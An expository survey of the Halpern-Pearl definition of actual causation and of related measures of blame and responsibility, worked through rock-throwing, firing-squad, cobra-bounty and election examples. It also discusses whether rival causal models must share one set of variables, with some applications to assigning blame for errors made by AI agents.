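# Actual causation in learned systems when the variables are fixed and the equations vary

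## Causal models and the definition of an actual cause

Actual causation relates one particular event to another that it brought about, as when this spark caused this fire. General causation relates kinds of events, as when smoking causes lung cancer. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Joseph Halpern (2015) gives that general claim alongside a particular one, that David's 30 years of heavy smoking caused him to get cancer last year. The general claim can be true while the particular one is false, since David's cancer may have had another cause. Philosophers also call general causation "type" causation and actual causation "token" or "singular" causation.

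Responsibility depends on what caused a particular event, not on general causal facts such as that stones break windows. A person who threw a stone owes money for a broken window only if their stone broke it. But causing a harm is not the same as being to blame for it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, treat causation as one ingredient of moral responsibility, alongside blameworthiness and intention.

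Under the law's simple test for actual causation, an event is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. This test works most of the time, but it fails when something else would have produced the same outcome. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl 2008; conference version 2001, journal version 2005) gives the legal example of two fires advancing on a house. Fire A arrives first and burns the house down, but fire B would have burned it down anyway. Fire A therefore fails the but-for test, yet most people, including juries, regard it as the cause. To explain why, Halpern and Pearl used causal models, which describe precisely what depends on what.

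### What a causal model contains

The gas grill example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) shows all the parts of a causal model. The grill cooks meat if someone connects the gas, turns the knob, presses the igniter and puts the meat on.

The signature of a model is a triple (U, V, R) that lists its variables and the values each can take. U is the set of exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model. For the grill these are Gas connected, Gas knob, Igniter and Meat on. V is the set of endogenous variables, whose values the model determines. These are Gas level, Flame and Meat cooked. R gives the range of each variable. R(Igniter) is {0, 1}, for not pressed and pressed, while R(Gas knob) is {0, 1, 2, 3}, for off, low, medium and high. R(Meat cooked) is also {0, 1, 2, 3}, from raw to well done.

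Each endogenous variable has a structural equation, a function that fixes its value given the values of the other variables:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

A causal model M is a signature together with one such equation for each endogenous variable. The equals sign works like an assignment in a programming language, so X = U + Y means that X gets its value from U + Y, but it does not follow that Y gets its value from X − U. Each equation represents a separate mechanism, which someone could change without changing the others.

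The grill model is acyclic, meaning its endogenous variables can be ordered (Gas level, Flame, Meat cooked) so that none depends on a later one. Nearly all work on actual causation uses acyclic models, because in them the exogenous values determine all the others. A context, written u, assigns a value to every exogenous variable. For example, in one context the gas is connected, the knob is on high, someone has pressed the igniter and the meat is on. Solving the equations in order then gives Gas level = 3, Flame = 3 and Meat cooked = 3. A model together with a context, (M, u), is a causal setting. Here, it describes one grill on one evening and determines the value of every variable.

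An intervention sets a variable by overriding its equation. Suppose someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, so that the flame is low whatever the gas level. The model represents this by replacing the equation for Flame with the constant 1, written Flame ← 1. Meat cooked falls to 1, meaning rare. Gas level stays at 3 because it is upstream of Flame, and an intervention can change only downstream variables.

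Causal formulas express such results. The formula [X ← x]φ means that φ would hold if an intervention set X to x. Here φ is any statement built from claims about the values of endogenous variables using "and", "or" and "not". In the grill's causal setting, [Flame ← 1](Meat cooked = 1) is true. [Meat cooked ← 1](Flame = 3) is also true, because the flame would still have been high if outside interference had made the meat rare. The notation (M, u) ⊨ ψ means that the formula ψ is true in the setting (M, u).

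Halpern and Pearl define actual causation using equations that are already causal. This may look circular, but they say they never meant to reduce causation to something else. The equations hold general causal knowledge, such as that lightning can start forest fires, and the definition uses this knowledge to determine what caused a particular fire. The equations, or a diagram of them, are not enough to identify the actual causes. For example, a model of the grill would have an arrow from Igniter to Flame even on an evening when nobody touched the igniter.

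In Halpern and Pearl's framework, only endogenous variables can be causes. Turning the knob in the grill model above therefore cannot be a cause of the meat's being well done, because the knob is exogenous. To make it a candidate, a modeller must make the knob endogenous and add an exogenous variable that determines its value. The examples below treat every action this way, though how such variables should get their values is disputed.

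### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl published a first definition in 2001 and an updated one in 2005. Halpern's version of 2015, the "modified" definition, is simpler than both, and researchers still use it: Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, take it as their starting point, as do Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*. Let X be one or more endogenous variables and x their values. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ in the causal setting (M, u) if three conditions hold:

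- AC1. (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ.
- AC2. There are a set W of endogenous variables, none of them in X, and values x′ for X, such that if (M, u) ⊨ W = w, then (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ.
- AC3. No smaller set of variables drawn from X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC1 requires that the cause and the outcome both happened. AC2 requires that the outcome would not have happened if the cause had been changed to some alternative x′ while a set W of other variables, possibly empty, was held at its actual values w. Together, W, w and x′ form a witness. If W is empty, AC2 is the ordinary but-for test, so any single event that is a but-for cause is an actual cause. AC3 requires that the cause include nothing unnecessary. If dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping it and sneezing would also pass AC1 and AC2, but AC3 excludes this combination because the sneeze is unnecessary.

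AC2 allows the variables in W to be held only at the values they actually had. The two earlier definitions also allowed other values, and then needed a further clause to limit this freedom. In Halpern's example, a prisoner can die in two ways: B can fire a gun that A has loaded for him, or C can act alone, loading a gun and firing it himself. In fact A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C does. The 2001 definition counted A's loading as a cause of the death, because it allowed W to be set so that B shoots and C does not, and in that setting the prisoner dies only if A loads the gun. The 2005 update fixed this example with a stronger clause. The modified definition needs no such clause, because it can hold B only at not shooting and C only at shooting.

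### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

The standard test case comes from the philosopher David Lewis. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's throw is just as accurate and would have shattered the bottle if Suzy's had not. People readily say that Suzy's throw caused the shattering and that Billy's did not.

Halpern and Pass model the story with five endogenous variables, each 0 or 1: ST (Suzy throws), BT (Billy throws), SH (Suzy's rock hits the bottle), BH (Billy's rock hits the intact bottle) and BS (the bottle shatters). A single exogenous variable U settles who throws, and in the context U = 11 both do. The remaining equations are:

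- SH = ST
- BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0, and otherwise 0
- BS = 1 if SH = 1 or BH = 1, and otherwise 0

The equation for BH encodes the fact that Suzy's rock arrives first, since Billy's rock can hit an intact bottle only if hers has not hit it. Halpern points out that the context could determine who is faster instead, and that the analysis would be the same.

Each row below gives the solution of the equations under one intervention.

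| Intervention | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ST ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ST ← 0, BH ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BT ← 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| BT ← 0, SH ← 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second row shows that Suzy's throw is not a but-for cause, because without it Billy's rock hits the bottle and breaks it. In the third row, BH stays at its actual value of 0 and the bottle survives. In symbols, (M, 11) ⊨ [ST ← 0, BH ← 0](BS = 0), so AC2 holds with W = {BH}. AC1 holds because Suzy threw and the bottle shattered, and AC3 holds because ST is a single variable. Suzy's throw is therefore an actual cause.

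Billy's throw fails AC2. Setting BT to 0 while holding SH at 0 would save the bottle, but SH was actually 1, and AC2 allows variables to be held only at their actual values. No other choice of W works, because when only BT changes, Suzy still throws and her rock still hits, and holding more variables at their actual values leaves BS at 1. Billy's throw is not part of a joint cause with Suzy's either. Setting both ST and BT to 0 keeps the bottle whole, but ST passes AC2 without BT, so AC3 rules out the pair. Woydt and colleagues' algorithm, which finds every actual cause in an acyclic model, returns only Suzy's throw and her rock's hitting as causes in this example.

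The third row describes an odd situation in which Billy throws with perfect aim and nothing is in the way, but his rock does not hit. Halpern and Pass grant that freezing variables like this seems "somewhat *ad hoc*" at first. They defend it as a way to isolate one route of influence among several. They compare a loan decision in which an applicant's gender matters in two ways, through salary and through how reliable the lender takes the applicant to be. To find the effect through salary alone, one holds perceived reliability at its actual value and varies gender. Suzy's throw also affects the bottle by two routes. It sends a rock at the bottle, and it keeps Billy's rock from hitting an intact one. The two effects cancel out, so her throw fails the but-for test, and holding BH at 0 blocks the second route.

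The definition does not always seem to match ordinary judgment. Halpern gives an example in which Bodyguard puts an antidote in Victim's coffee. Assassin then adds poison, which he would not have done without the antidote there, perhaps because he only wants to make Bodyguard look good. Victim drinks the coffee and lives. If we hold the poison at its actual value and remove the antidote, Victim dies, so the antidote is an actual cause of the survival. Most people would object that the antidote only counteracted a poison that would not have been there without it. Halpern's remedy is to rank situations by how normal they are and disregard witnesses that are too abnormal.

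Halpern writes that he knows of no way to argue convincingly that any definition is the right one, and that the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful. Researchers keep proposing rival definitions and finding new counterexamples. According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of counterfactuals, the Halpern-Pearl definitions remain the most influential account.

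### Causes and parts of causes

X in the definition may be several variables, so a cause can be a conjunction of events. Suppose two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same instant, and either bullet alone would have killed her. Let S1 and S2 stand for the shots and D for the death, with D = 1 if S1 = 1 or S2 = 1.

Neither shot satisfies AC2 by itself. If S1 is set to 0, the other bullet still kills the prisoner, whether or not W includes S2, because the actual value of S2 is 1. If both are set to 0, the prisoner lives, so the conjunction S1 = 1 ∧ S2 = 1 satisfies AC2. It also satisfies AC3, because neither conjunct satisfies AC2 alone. The actual cause is therefore the two shots together, and each shot is what Halpern calls part of a cause, meaning one conjunct of it. Billy's throw is not part of any cause, because Suzy's rock got there first, whereas the soldiers' bullets arrived together.

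If one bullet would only have wounded the prisoner and it took two to kill her, the equation becomes D = 1 if S1 = 1 and S2 = 1. If either shot had not been fired, she would have lived, so each shot is a but-for cause and a full actual cause. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) works through a case of this kind with two assassins. Under the two older definitions, each shot is a cause in both stories. Halpern considers it an advantage of the modified definition that it distinguishes them.

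The drawback is that the technical sense of "cause" no longer matches everyday speech. The legal study *Overdetermined Atrocities* (2012) describes a firing squad of eight who all shoot at once, so the prisoner would die even if any one soldier did not shoot. Under the modified definition, the cause is all eight shots together. It would be strange to tell a soldier that his shot was not a cause, and Halpern advises reading "part of a cause" where ordinary language has "cause". A numerical grade can then reflect how many events make up the cause. *AUDITA* (2026), which presents a method for tracing bad outcomes in groups of autonomous AI agents, combines the modified definition with a degree of responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other events that would also have had to change. Each soldier gets 1/8 in the squad of eight and would get 1/2 in a squad of two.

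The wider reading still leaves hard cases. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) describes a case in which Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. Julie's dose is a but-for cause, so AC3 excludes Jane's dose from being even part of a cause, and the definition gives no support to the view that Jane helped to poison Bob. Yet if Jane gave 1 per cent of a lethal dose and Julie the other 99, Jane's contribution would be a full cause, because Bob would have lived without it.

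### Every verdict is relative to a model

All these results hold relative to a causal setting (M, u), and a different M can reverse them. Both soldier stories have the same variables, S1, S2 and D, with the same actual values. They differ only in the equation for D, which determines whether each shot is a cause or only part of one. A coroner who knows that both soldiers fired, but not whether one bullet would have been enough, does not know which of the two models is correct.

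The choice of variables matters as much. Halpern and Pearl note that if no variable stands for oxygen, or only an exogenous one does, then oxygen cannot be a cause of a fire. That is sensible for a forest fire but perhaps not for a fire on Mount Everest. In a less obvious example from Halpern, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned the forest down. With three variables, for lightning, match and fire, this has the same structure as the simultaneous shots, and lightning and match are each part of a cause. We can add a fourth variable that equals 1 when there is a dropped match and no lightning, and let the fire occur if there is lightning or if this new variable is 1. The forest burns in the same circumstances as before. But the new variable was actually 0, and if we hold it at 0, removing the lightning prevents the fire, so lightning is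 now a full cause and the match is no longer part of one.

Halpern and Pearl regard this as "a feature of our model, not a bug", because it shifts the argument to which model better represents the situation, which is what people argue about in court anyway. Some models are plainly wrong. Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, gives two basic requirements for a model. It must yield the values the variables actually had, and the counterfactuals it implies must all be true. More than one model can meet these requirements. For example, a version of the rock-throwing story with only ST, BT and BS meets both but does not distinguish Suzy's causal role from Billy's. Someone has to choose the variables and equations before the definition gives a verdict.

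## The standard assumption: one set of variables, many possible equations

A coroner who does not know whether one bullet would have killed the prisoner is unsure about the equation for D. Formal work on blame and responsibility usually treats all uncertainty about causal models as uncertainty about their equations. Under this fixed-signature assumption, all the models that someone considers possible have the same signature and differ only in their equations.

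An epistemic state describes what someone believes about causal models. It consists of a set K of causal settings and a probability distribution Pr over them, plus a utility function where one is needed. A causal setting is a model together with a context, so Pr covers uncertainty about both. The coroner may be unsure of the context (whether the second soldier fired) or of the equations (whether one bullet would have been enough). The fixed-signature assumption requires all the models in K to have the same triple (U, V, R).

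### Two reasons for an equation to vary

Even someone who is certain of a model M has to consider other equations, because an intervention replaces one of M's equations and so produces a counterfactual model. This is different from being unsure whether M or a rival M′ is correct. The coroner has two rival models, each with its own counterfactual versions, such as the one in which the first soldier does not shoot.

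Researchers have not always kept the signature fixed under interventions. In *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* (2000), Halpern gave the model that results from an intervention a smaller signature. It left out the intervened variables, and it left out the exogenous variables because the definition also fixed the context. Halpern and Pearl kept the exogenous variables but still removed the intervened ones. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner keep every variable and change M only by replacing the equation for X with X = x. In *Unintended Consequences* (2026), Halpern, Piermont and Vierø also define the counterfactual model over the same set of variables.

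The two versions give the same values for the remaining variables, but definitions of blame require the intervened variable to stay in the model. These definitions depend on whether an action caused an outcome in the model where someone has set the action variable, which makes literal sense only if the model still contains that variable.

### From explanation to degree of blame

Uncertainty about models came into this framework through work on explanation. In the second part of *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl defined an explanation relative to what a person already knows. Roughly, it is a fact the person is unsure of that would, if true, be a cause of the event. They borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in which Mr Johansson has lung cancer after years of working in asbestos manufacturing. His job explains the cancer to someone who already knows that asbestos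 causes it, but someone who knows only about the job needs to hear the part of the causal model that links asbestos to cancer. To cover this second case, Halpern and Pearl let an epistemic state contain pairs of a model and a context.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), put a probability distribution on pairs of a context and a set of equations. In their example, a doctor who gives a patient a drug may not know whether the patient has high blood pressure, which is part of the context, or what the drug's side effects are, which the equations describe. If the patient dies of the drug, the doctor caused the death, but how much the doctor is to blame depends on both uncertainties.

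Their definition starts from the degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), with k the number of other changes needed, or 0 if the action was not a cause. The degree of blame is the expected degree of responsibility, averaged over everything the agent considered possible before acting:

blame of X ← x for φ = Σ Pr(M, u) × (responsibility of X = x for φ in (M, u) once X is set to x)

Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 for the death, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks every rifle is equally likely to have the live bullet, all ten have degree of blame 1/10.

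In another example, Suzy is about to throw her rock and thinks four situations are equally likely. If the bottle is already broken, her responsibility is 0. If Billy throws extra hard and both rocks hit together, her responsibility is 1/2. If her rock arrives first, or if Billy doesn't throw, her responsibility is 1. Her degree of blame is therefore (0 + 1/2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5/8.

Chockler and Halpern use a single model even though Suzy is unsure how the rocks will reach the bottle. They give BT a third value, for an extra hard throw, and the context determines which value BT takes. The same method works whenever the candidate models share a signature. A modeller can add an exogenous variable whose value selects one of the candidate equations, so that uncertainty about the equations becomes uncertainty about the context.

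The degree of blame depends on which beliefs go into K. If the doctor had never heard of the side effects, the degree of blame is 0 relative to the doctor's actual beliefs. It is high relative to the beliefs the doctor would have had after reading the medical literature and checking the patient's blood pressure. Beliefs held after the event can give yet another answer. Suppose Joe sprays his cornfield with an insecticide that raises Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 per cent, and a cold costs $300. Before anyone falls ill, the spraying costs Glenn $30 on average. Once Glenn has a cold, the probability that the spraying caused it is one third, which suggests damages of $100. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have used each of these sets of beliefs.

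They do not require the models in K to share a signature. Their definition requires only that the action variable and the variables in φ appear in every model. When they analyze how hard blame is to compute, they count each model's endogenous variables separately.

### Blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner added the requirement that all the models in K have the same signature in 2018. They assume this "for ease of exposition" and give no other reason. Their epistemic state has three parts, (Pr, K, **u**). The new part, **u**, is a utility function on worlds, where a world is a complete assignment of values to the endogenous variables. One endogenous variable, A, is the action variable, and its range is the set of actions open to the agent.

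For an action a, an alternative a′ and an outcome φ, they define

δ(a, a′, φ) = max(0, Pr([A ← a]φ) − Pr([A ← a′]φ))

Here Pr([A ← a]φ) is the total probability of the causal settings in which doing a would lead to φ. δ measures how much more likely φ is if the agent does a than if it does a′. Unlike degree of blame, δ does not use actual causation.

In one of their examples, six people will die if an agent does nothing. If the agent pulls a lever, five of them will still die, but the sixth will die with probability 0.2. δ for doing nothing is 0 for each of the five deaths and 0.8 for the sixth.

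Blame also depends on what the alternative would have cost. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, then δ for Tom's death is 1, but few people would blame Bob. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore pick out some variables as action-cost variables, such as how dangerous or difficult an action is. The expected cost c(a) is the average utility lost when these variables take the values that a would give them and everything else in the causal setting stays as it was. The degree of blameworthiness of a relative to a′ is then

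db(a, a′, φ) = δ(a, a′, φ) × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

The number N must be larger than the cost of any available action. As N grows, the fraction approaches 1, so cost matters less. If the alternative costs no more than what the agent did, the fraction is exactly 1. The overall degree of blameworthiness of a is the largest value of db over all the alternatives.

As with degree of blame, Pr need not represent the agent's own beliefs. A driver who has had several beers may believe that an accident is unlikely, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would not judge the driver by that belief. Their definition allows whatever distribution seems most appropriate.

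### Two errors and one failure

An example from *Of Errors and Echoes* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how these measures work and how they differ. The researchers train language-model agents to use software tools and need to decide which of an agent's steps to penalise when a task fails. If a run contains two errors, E1 and E2, and ends in a failure F, the record fits both F = E1 ∨ E2 (either error is enough) and F = E1 ∧ E2 (both are needed).

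Suppose a shopping agent orders the wrong item (E1 = 1) and pays by the wrong method (E2 = 1), and the customer rejects the order (F = 1). Under the OR equation, the customer would reject an order with either mistake, while under the AND equation, the customer would reject only an order with both. Both models have the same signature.

As with the soldiers' shots, E1's status under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition depends on the equation. Under OR, E1 = 1 is only part of the full cause, E1 = 1 ∧ E2 = 1. Under AND, E1 = 1 is a full actual cause, because correcting the item alone would have saved the order.

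Now suppose that, before the agent picks an item, the probability of the OR equation is 0.7 and the probability of the AND equation is 0.3. Suppose also that Pr(E2 = 1) = 0.8 whichever equation is right and whichever item the agent picks. This gives four cases:

| Equation | E2 | Probability | F if E1 ← 1 | F if E1 ← 0 | Responsibility of E1 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 0.56 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
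| OR | 0 | 0.14 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent picks the wrong item, the order fails in the first three cases, so the probability of failure is 0.56 + 0.14 + 0.24 = 0.94. If it picks the right item, the order fails only in the first case, with probability 0.56, so δ = 0.94 − 0.56 = 0.38. With equal costs, the cost factor is 1 and E1's blameworthiness is 0.38. If picking the right item cost 2 units more and N were 10, blameworthiness would fall to 0.38 × 8/10 = 0.304.

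Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, the average of the last column, is higher at 0.56 × 1/2 + 0.14 + 0.24 = 0.66. The 0.28 difference comes entirely from the first row, where the order would have failed anyway. Degree of blame assigns E1 half the responsibility in that case, while δ assigns it none.

Both equations predict failure when both errors occur, so the failed run leaves their probabilities at 0.7 and 0.3, and the probability that E1 was a full cause is 0.3. Diao and colleagues divide the penalty equally among decisions that share a consequence, because what each decision contributed cannot be determined from a single run. They describe this as a neutral convention.

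### Responsibility for AI systems

*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers 2023) uses the same kind of epistemic state without the utility function, and again assumes a shared signature, this time "for simplicity". Beckers wants a definition that people can apply to an AI system's decisions and that the system itself could use to make them, so he sets minimal conditions on the agent. Any action that results from the program running correctly counts as under the system's control, and a fixed action variable ranges over what the system could do.

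An agent that does a is then responsible for an outcome O = o if a caused the outcome and the agent's beliefs meet an epistemic condition. For causation Beckers uses his own definition, counterfactual NESS, instead of the modified Halpern-Pearl one. The epistemic condition requires some alternative a′ for which one of these holds:

1. Pr(O = o | [A ← a]) > Pr(O = o | [A ← a′])
2. These two probabilities are equal, and the agent thinks a more likely to cause the outcome than a′.

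The first part is Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's idea that an agent should not make a bad outcome more likely. The second comes from the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, who ask whether the agent made it more likely that its own action would cause the outcome. Beckers combines the two because each fails alone, and gives priority to the first.

A bomb example shows why the first part has priority. Two assassins each have a switch, and the bomb explodes if either switch is on. The second assassin thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the first will turn on his switch. Turning on his own switch would raise the probability of an explosion from 0.6 to 1. But leaving it off keeps an extra detonator active, which would help cause the explosion if the first switch were on. Turning his switch on therefore has a 0.4 probability of causing the explosion, and leaving it off has a 0.6 probability.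 An agent who cared only about not being a cause would turn it on. Beckers takes this to show that the probability of the outcome matters more than the probability of causing it.

The second part covers agents who are sure that the outcome will happen anyway. If every member of a firing squad is certain that the others will shoot, no member makes the death more likely, so nobody would be responsible under the first part alone. In the shopping example, an agent that was certain of the OR equation and of a wrong payment would have δ = 0 for picking the wrong item. Beckers would still hold it responsible, because it could have avoided being a cause without making failure more likely. With the probabilities in the table, the first part already applies, since 0.94 is greater than 0.56.

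Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility as the increase in the probability of the outcome plus a weighted increase in the probability of causing it. For example, two assassins have probabilities of shooting of 0.9 and 0.1, and on this occasion both shoot. If one bullet is enough to kill (the OR case), the reliable assassin's shot raises the probability of death by 0.9, because the other was unlikely to shoot, while the unreliable assassin's shot raises it by only 0.1. If it takes two bullets (the AND case), the figures swap. Beckers reports that people in psychology experiments judged such cases in the same way, holding the more typical agent more responsible in the OR case and the less typical agent more responsible in the AND case. Changing the equation can therefore reverse which agent is more responsible, even when the variables and the agents' habits stay the same.

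### Beliefs over every model on a fixed set of variables

The shopping example considered only two possible equations, whereas Halpern and colleagues allow all of them. They fix a finite set of exogenous and endogenous variables, each with a finite range, and let the agent have beliefs over the set of all acyclic models on those variables, which is also finite. For example, if F depends only on E1 and E2, it has 16 possible equations, including OR and AND.

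One model, M*, is true and stays the same over time. Each period has a new context, drawn at random from a distribution π that the agent knows. The agent intervenes on some variables and then observes some variables, possibly different ones. Utility is an endogenous variable, UTIL, with its own equation. The agent values an action for its immediate utility and for what the agent may learn from it about the model, which can improve later choices.

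After each observation, the agent multiplies the probability of each model by the probability, under π, that the model would have produced what the agent saw, and then rescales so that the total is 1. This fails if the agent sees something that was impossible under every model to which it had given positive probability. Halpern and colleagues therefore give the agent a conditional probability system, which supplies beliefs for every non-empty set of models, including sets to which the agent had given probability 0, so that it still has beliefs to use after such an observation.

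Their main example is set in colonial India, where a governor offered a bounty for dead cobras and local people began to breed them. The model's five variables are the snake population, the bounty, hunting, breeding and the governor's utility (UTIL). The governor expects the bounty to reduce the snake population from 1 to 0, for a utility of −1, compared with −2 without a bounty. Instead the population rises to 2 and his utility is −5. He cannot explain this with his old beliefs, so he adopts the true model and withdraws the bounty.

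The governor had not thought of breeding. His model still includes a variable for it, but his equations make that variable irrelevant to the number of snakes. This lets Halpern and colleagues represent an agent who overlooks a variable without changing the signature.

Having finitely many models also makes it possible to prove a result about learning. Suppose that the context never varies and the agent's set of possible models includes the true one. Every change in belief then rules out at least one model, so the changes must eventually stop, and the agent settles on an action, which may be a mistake. For example, an imaginary tribe believes that the sun rises only because they pray each morning, and since they never skip a prayer, they never see evidence against this.

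When the context does vary, the agent may never settle. In one example, the agent believes that one of two options, R or L, succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, but it doesn't know which is which. In fact both succeed 50 per cent of the time. Whichever option the agent keeps choosing looks like the worse one, so it switches between them forever. A shared signature lets the agent express the true model, but the agent must also give that model some probability.

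### The case for a shared signature

Both Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and Beckers justify the assumption by ease and simplicity, but their definitions provide a stronger reason for it. Pr([A ← a]φ) is the sum of the probabilities of the settings in which [A ← a]φ is true, so the formula must be either true or false in every model. If one model of the shopping example had no variable for rejection, F = 1 would be neither true nor false in it, and δ would be undefined without some further rule.

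The models also need a common set of actions, because blameworthiness is a maximum over the alternatives to what the agent did. If the agent had two possible actions in one model and three in another, it would be unclear what to compare.

Utilities depend most on a shared signature, because they are assigned to worlds, and a world gives a value to every endogenous variable. With a shared signature, one utility function covers all the models. Without one, we would have to compare the utilities of worlds described by different variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare utilities again when they define intention. In their example, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, and expects Sibella to die too. To test whether he intended Rufus's death, they suppose that Rufus would die whatever Louis did, and ask whether planting the bomb would still be better for Louis. It would not, so he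 intended the death. He would still have planted the bomb if it had made no difference to Sibella, so he did not intend hers. Applying this test across an epistemic state requires every model to have a variable for each death.

A shared signature also helps when judging actual causation. Adding a variable to a model can turn part of a cause into a full cause, as in the forest fire with lightning and a dropped match. If the models in K had different variables, their results could differ merely because one model was more detailed. Beckers's second condition uses the probability that an action caused an outcome, which combines results from all the models in K. With a shared signature, those results can differ only because of the equations or the context, which are what the agent is unsure about.

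Logicians have built the assumption into a formal language for reasoning about causation and knowledge together. *Causal Kripke Models* (2023) describes a structure in which several possible worlds share one signature, but the same variable may have a different equation in each world. *From Type to Token* (2026), which develops a different formalism for effects on particular individuals, recommends causal Kripke models when it is uncertain which causal model applies.

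Still, most of these definitions don't require a fully shared signature. For the formula for δ, the models need to share only the action variable, its range, and the variables in φ. For the utility function, they must share all the endogenous variables, but the exogenous ones could differ, since worlds do not include them. Only the model of Halpern, Piermont and Vierø also requires the exogenous variables to match, because it applies one distribution over contexts to every model.

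A defender of the assumption can reply that it is easy to give two models with different variables a shared signature by including all the variables in both and letting the equations ignore the irrelevant ones, as with the governor and the breeding of snakes. This works when the modeller knows the full list of variables, as someone telling the cobra story afterwards does, but it does not help an agent who has to choose the variables in advance.

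Halpern and colleagues partly represent such an agent in an extension of their model. The agent suspects that its beliefs are incomplete but cannot say how. It assigns each action a probability of revealing something it could not have foreseen, and a single value to making such a discovery. It may therefore experiment when its familiar options look poor. But the probabilities and the value do not indicate which variable or equation is missing, and the modeller still fixes the signature from outside.

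## Variables without parents

Researchers who agree on the list of variables still disagree about how to treat root variables, which are variables with no endogenous parents. Suzy's throw is a root variable in the rock-throwing story, and so is an AI agent's action in a model that includes none of its causes.

### How researchers treat root variables

In the Halpern-Pearl framework, only endogenous variables can be causes, so a modeller has to set Suzy's throw equal to an exogenous variable, as in ST = U. Authors often omit such equations because they are trivial. Beckers models two assassins with the single equation V = A1 ∨ A2, where V is the victim's death, and says it is standard practice to leave the equations for A1 and A2 implicit. The exogenous variables then represent only background conditions and noise.

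An endogenous variable can also have no parents, in which case its equation must be a constant, as Galhotra and Halpern (2024) point out in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*. Every intervention creates such a variable. For example, ST ← 0 replaces Suzy's equation with ST = 0. A modeller could also write ST = 1 from the start. Suzy's throw would still be a cause of the shattering, but the model instead of the context would determine whether she throws. Someone unsure whether she throws would then be unsure about the equation (ST = 1 or ST = 0), not the context.

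Gallow (2018), in *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, treats exogenous variables as ordinary root variables with assigned values, and lets them be causes. In one of Gallow's examples, there are five neurons, of which A and C are exogenous and both fire. C makes D fire and stops B from firing, and E fires if B or D does. C's firing is a cause of E's firing, even though C has no equation. Interventions work differently here too, because setting D to 0 deletes D's equation and makes D exogenous. This changes the model's signature, even though the model keeps all five variables.

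Some authors in the Halpern-Pearl tradition allow interventions on exogenous variables. *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern, 2020) does so "for technical reasons", and its rule for [U ← u]φ replaces the value of U in the context without changing any equation. Galhotra and Halpern also allow these interventions but call the practice "conceptually somewhat inconsistent", because factors outside the model are supposed to set exogenous variables. In their farming example, a farmer can observe the weather but cannot change it.

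Translating between these conventions is usually easy. If X is exogenous in one model, a modeller can make it endogenous by adding the equation X = U_X, without changing any counterfactual about the other variables. The choice matters in the Halpern-Pearl tradition because its definition of an actual cause holds exogenous variables fixed at their actual values.

### An election with two verdicts

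Halpern (2018), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, discusses an example from the philosopher Jonathan Livengood. A Republican wins easily in an overwhelmingly Republican district. Jill, who would normally have voted Democrat, stayed home because the process disgusted her. Jack, who would normally have voted Republican, stayed home because he correctly assumed his vote would make no difference. In a naive model where anyone could have voted either way, both abstentions are causes of the Republican victory. If enough Republicans had switched sides, a Democratic vote from Jack would have changed the result.

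Halpern uses the 2005 definition here, but the modified definition gives a similar answer. Suppose the Republican won by 5 votes to 2. If one Republican voter had switched and Jack had voted Democrat, the vote would have tied 4–4. Either change alone would have left the Republican ahead. The voter's choice and Jack's abstention are therefore a joint cause of the victory, so Jack's abstention is part of a cause, and so is Jill's by the same reasoning.

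Suppose that everyone's preferences are exogenous and only the decision to vote is endogenous. If two Republican voters had stayed home and Jill had voted, the vote would have tied 3–3, and no two of these three changes would have been enough. Jill's abstention is therefore still part of a cause, but AC3 removes Jack's abstention from any combination because his vote could only have helped the Republican.

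Halpern finds this result fairly reasonable. Analysts explain a close vote in Congress by pointing to the swing voters, not to the staunch supporters of either side. The same method helps with the 2000 US presidential election. People say that Ralph Nader caused Al Gore's defeat, but nobody says that Gore caused Nader's. In a naive model, Gore's voters are as much a cause of Nader's defeat as Nader's voters are of Gore's. If a large enough share of the Bush and Gore votes is exogenous, only the votes for Nader still count as causes.

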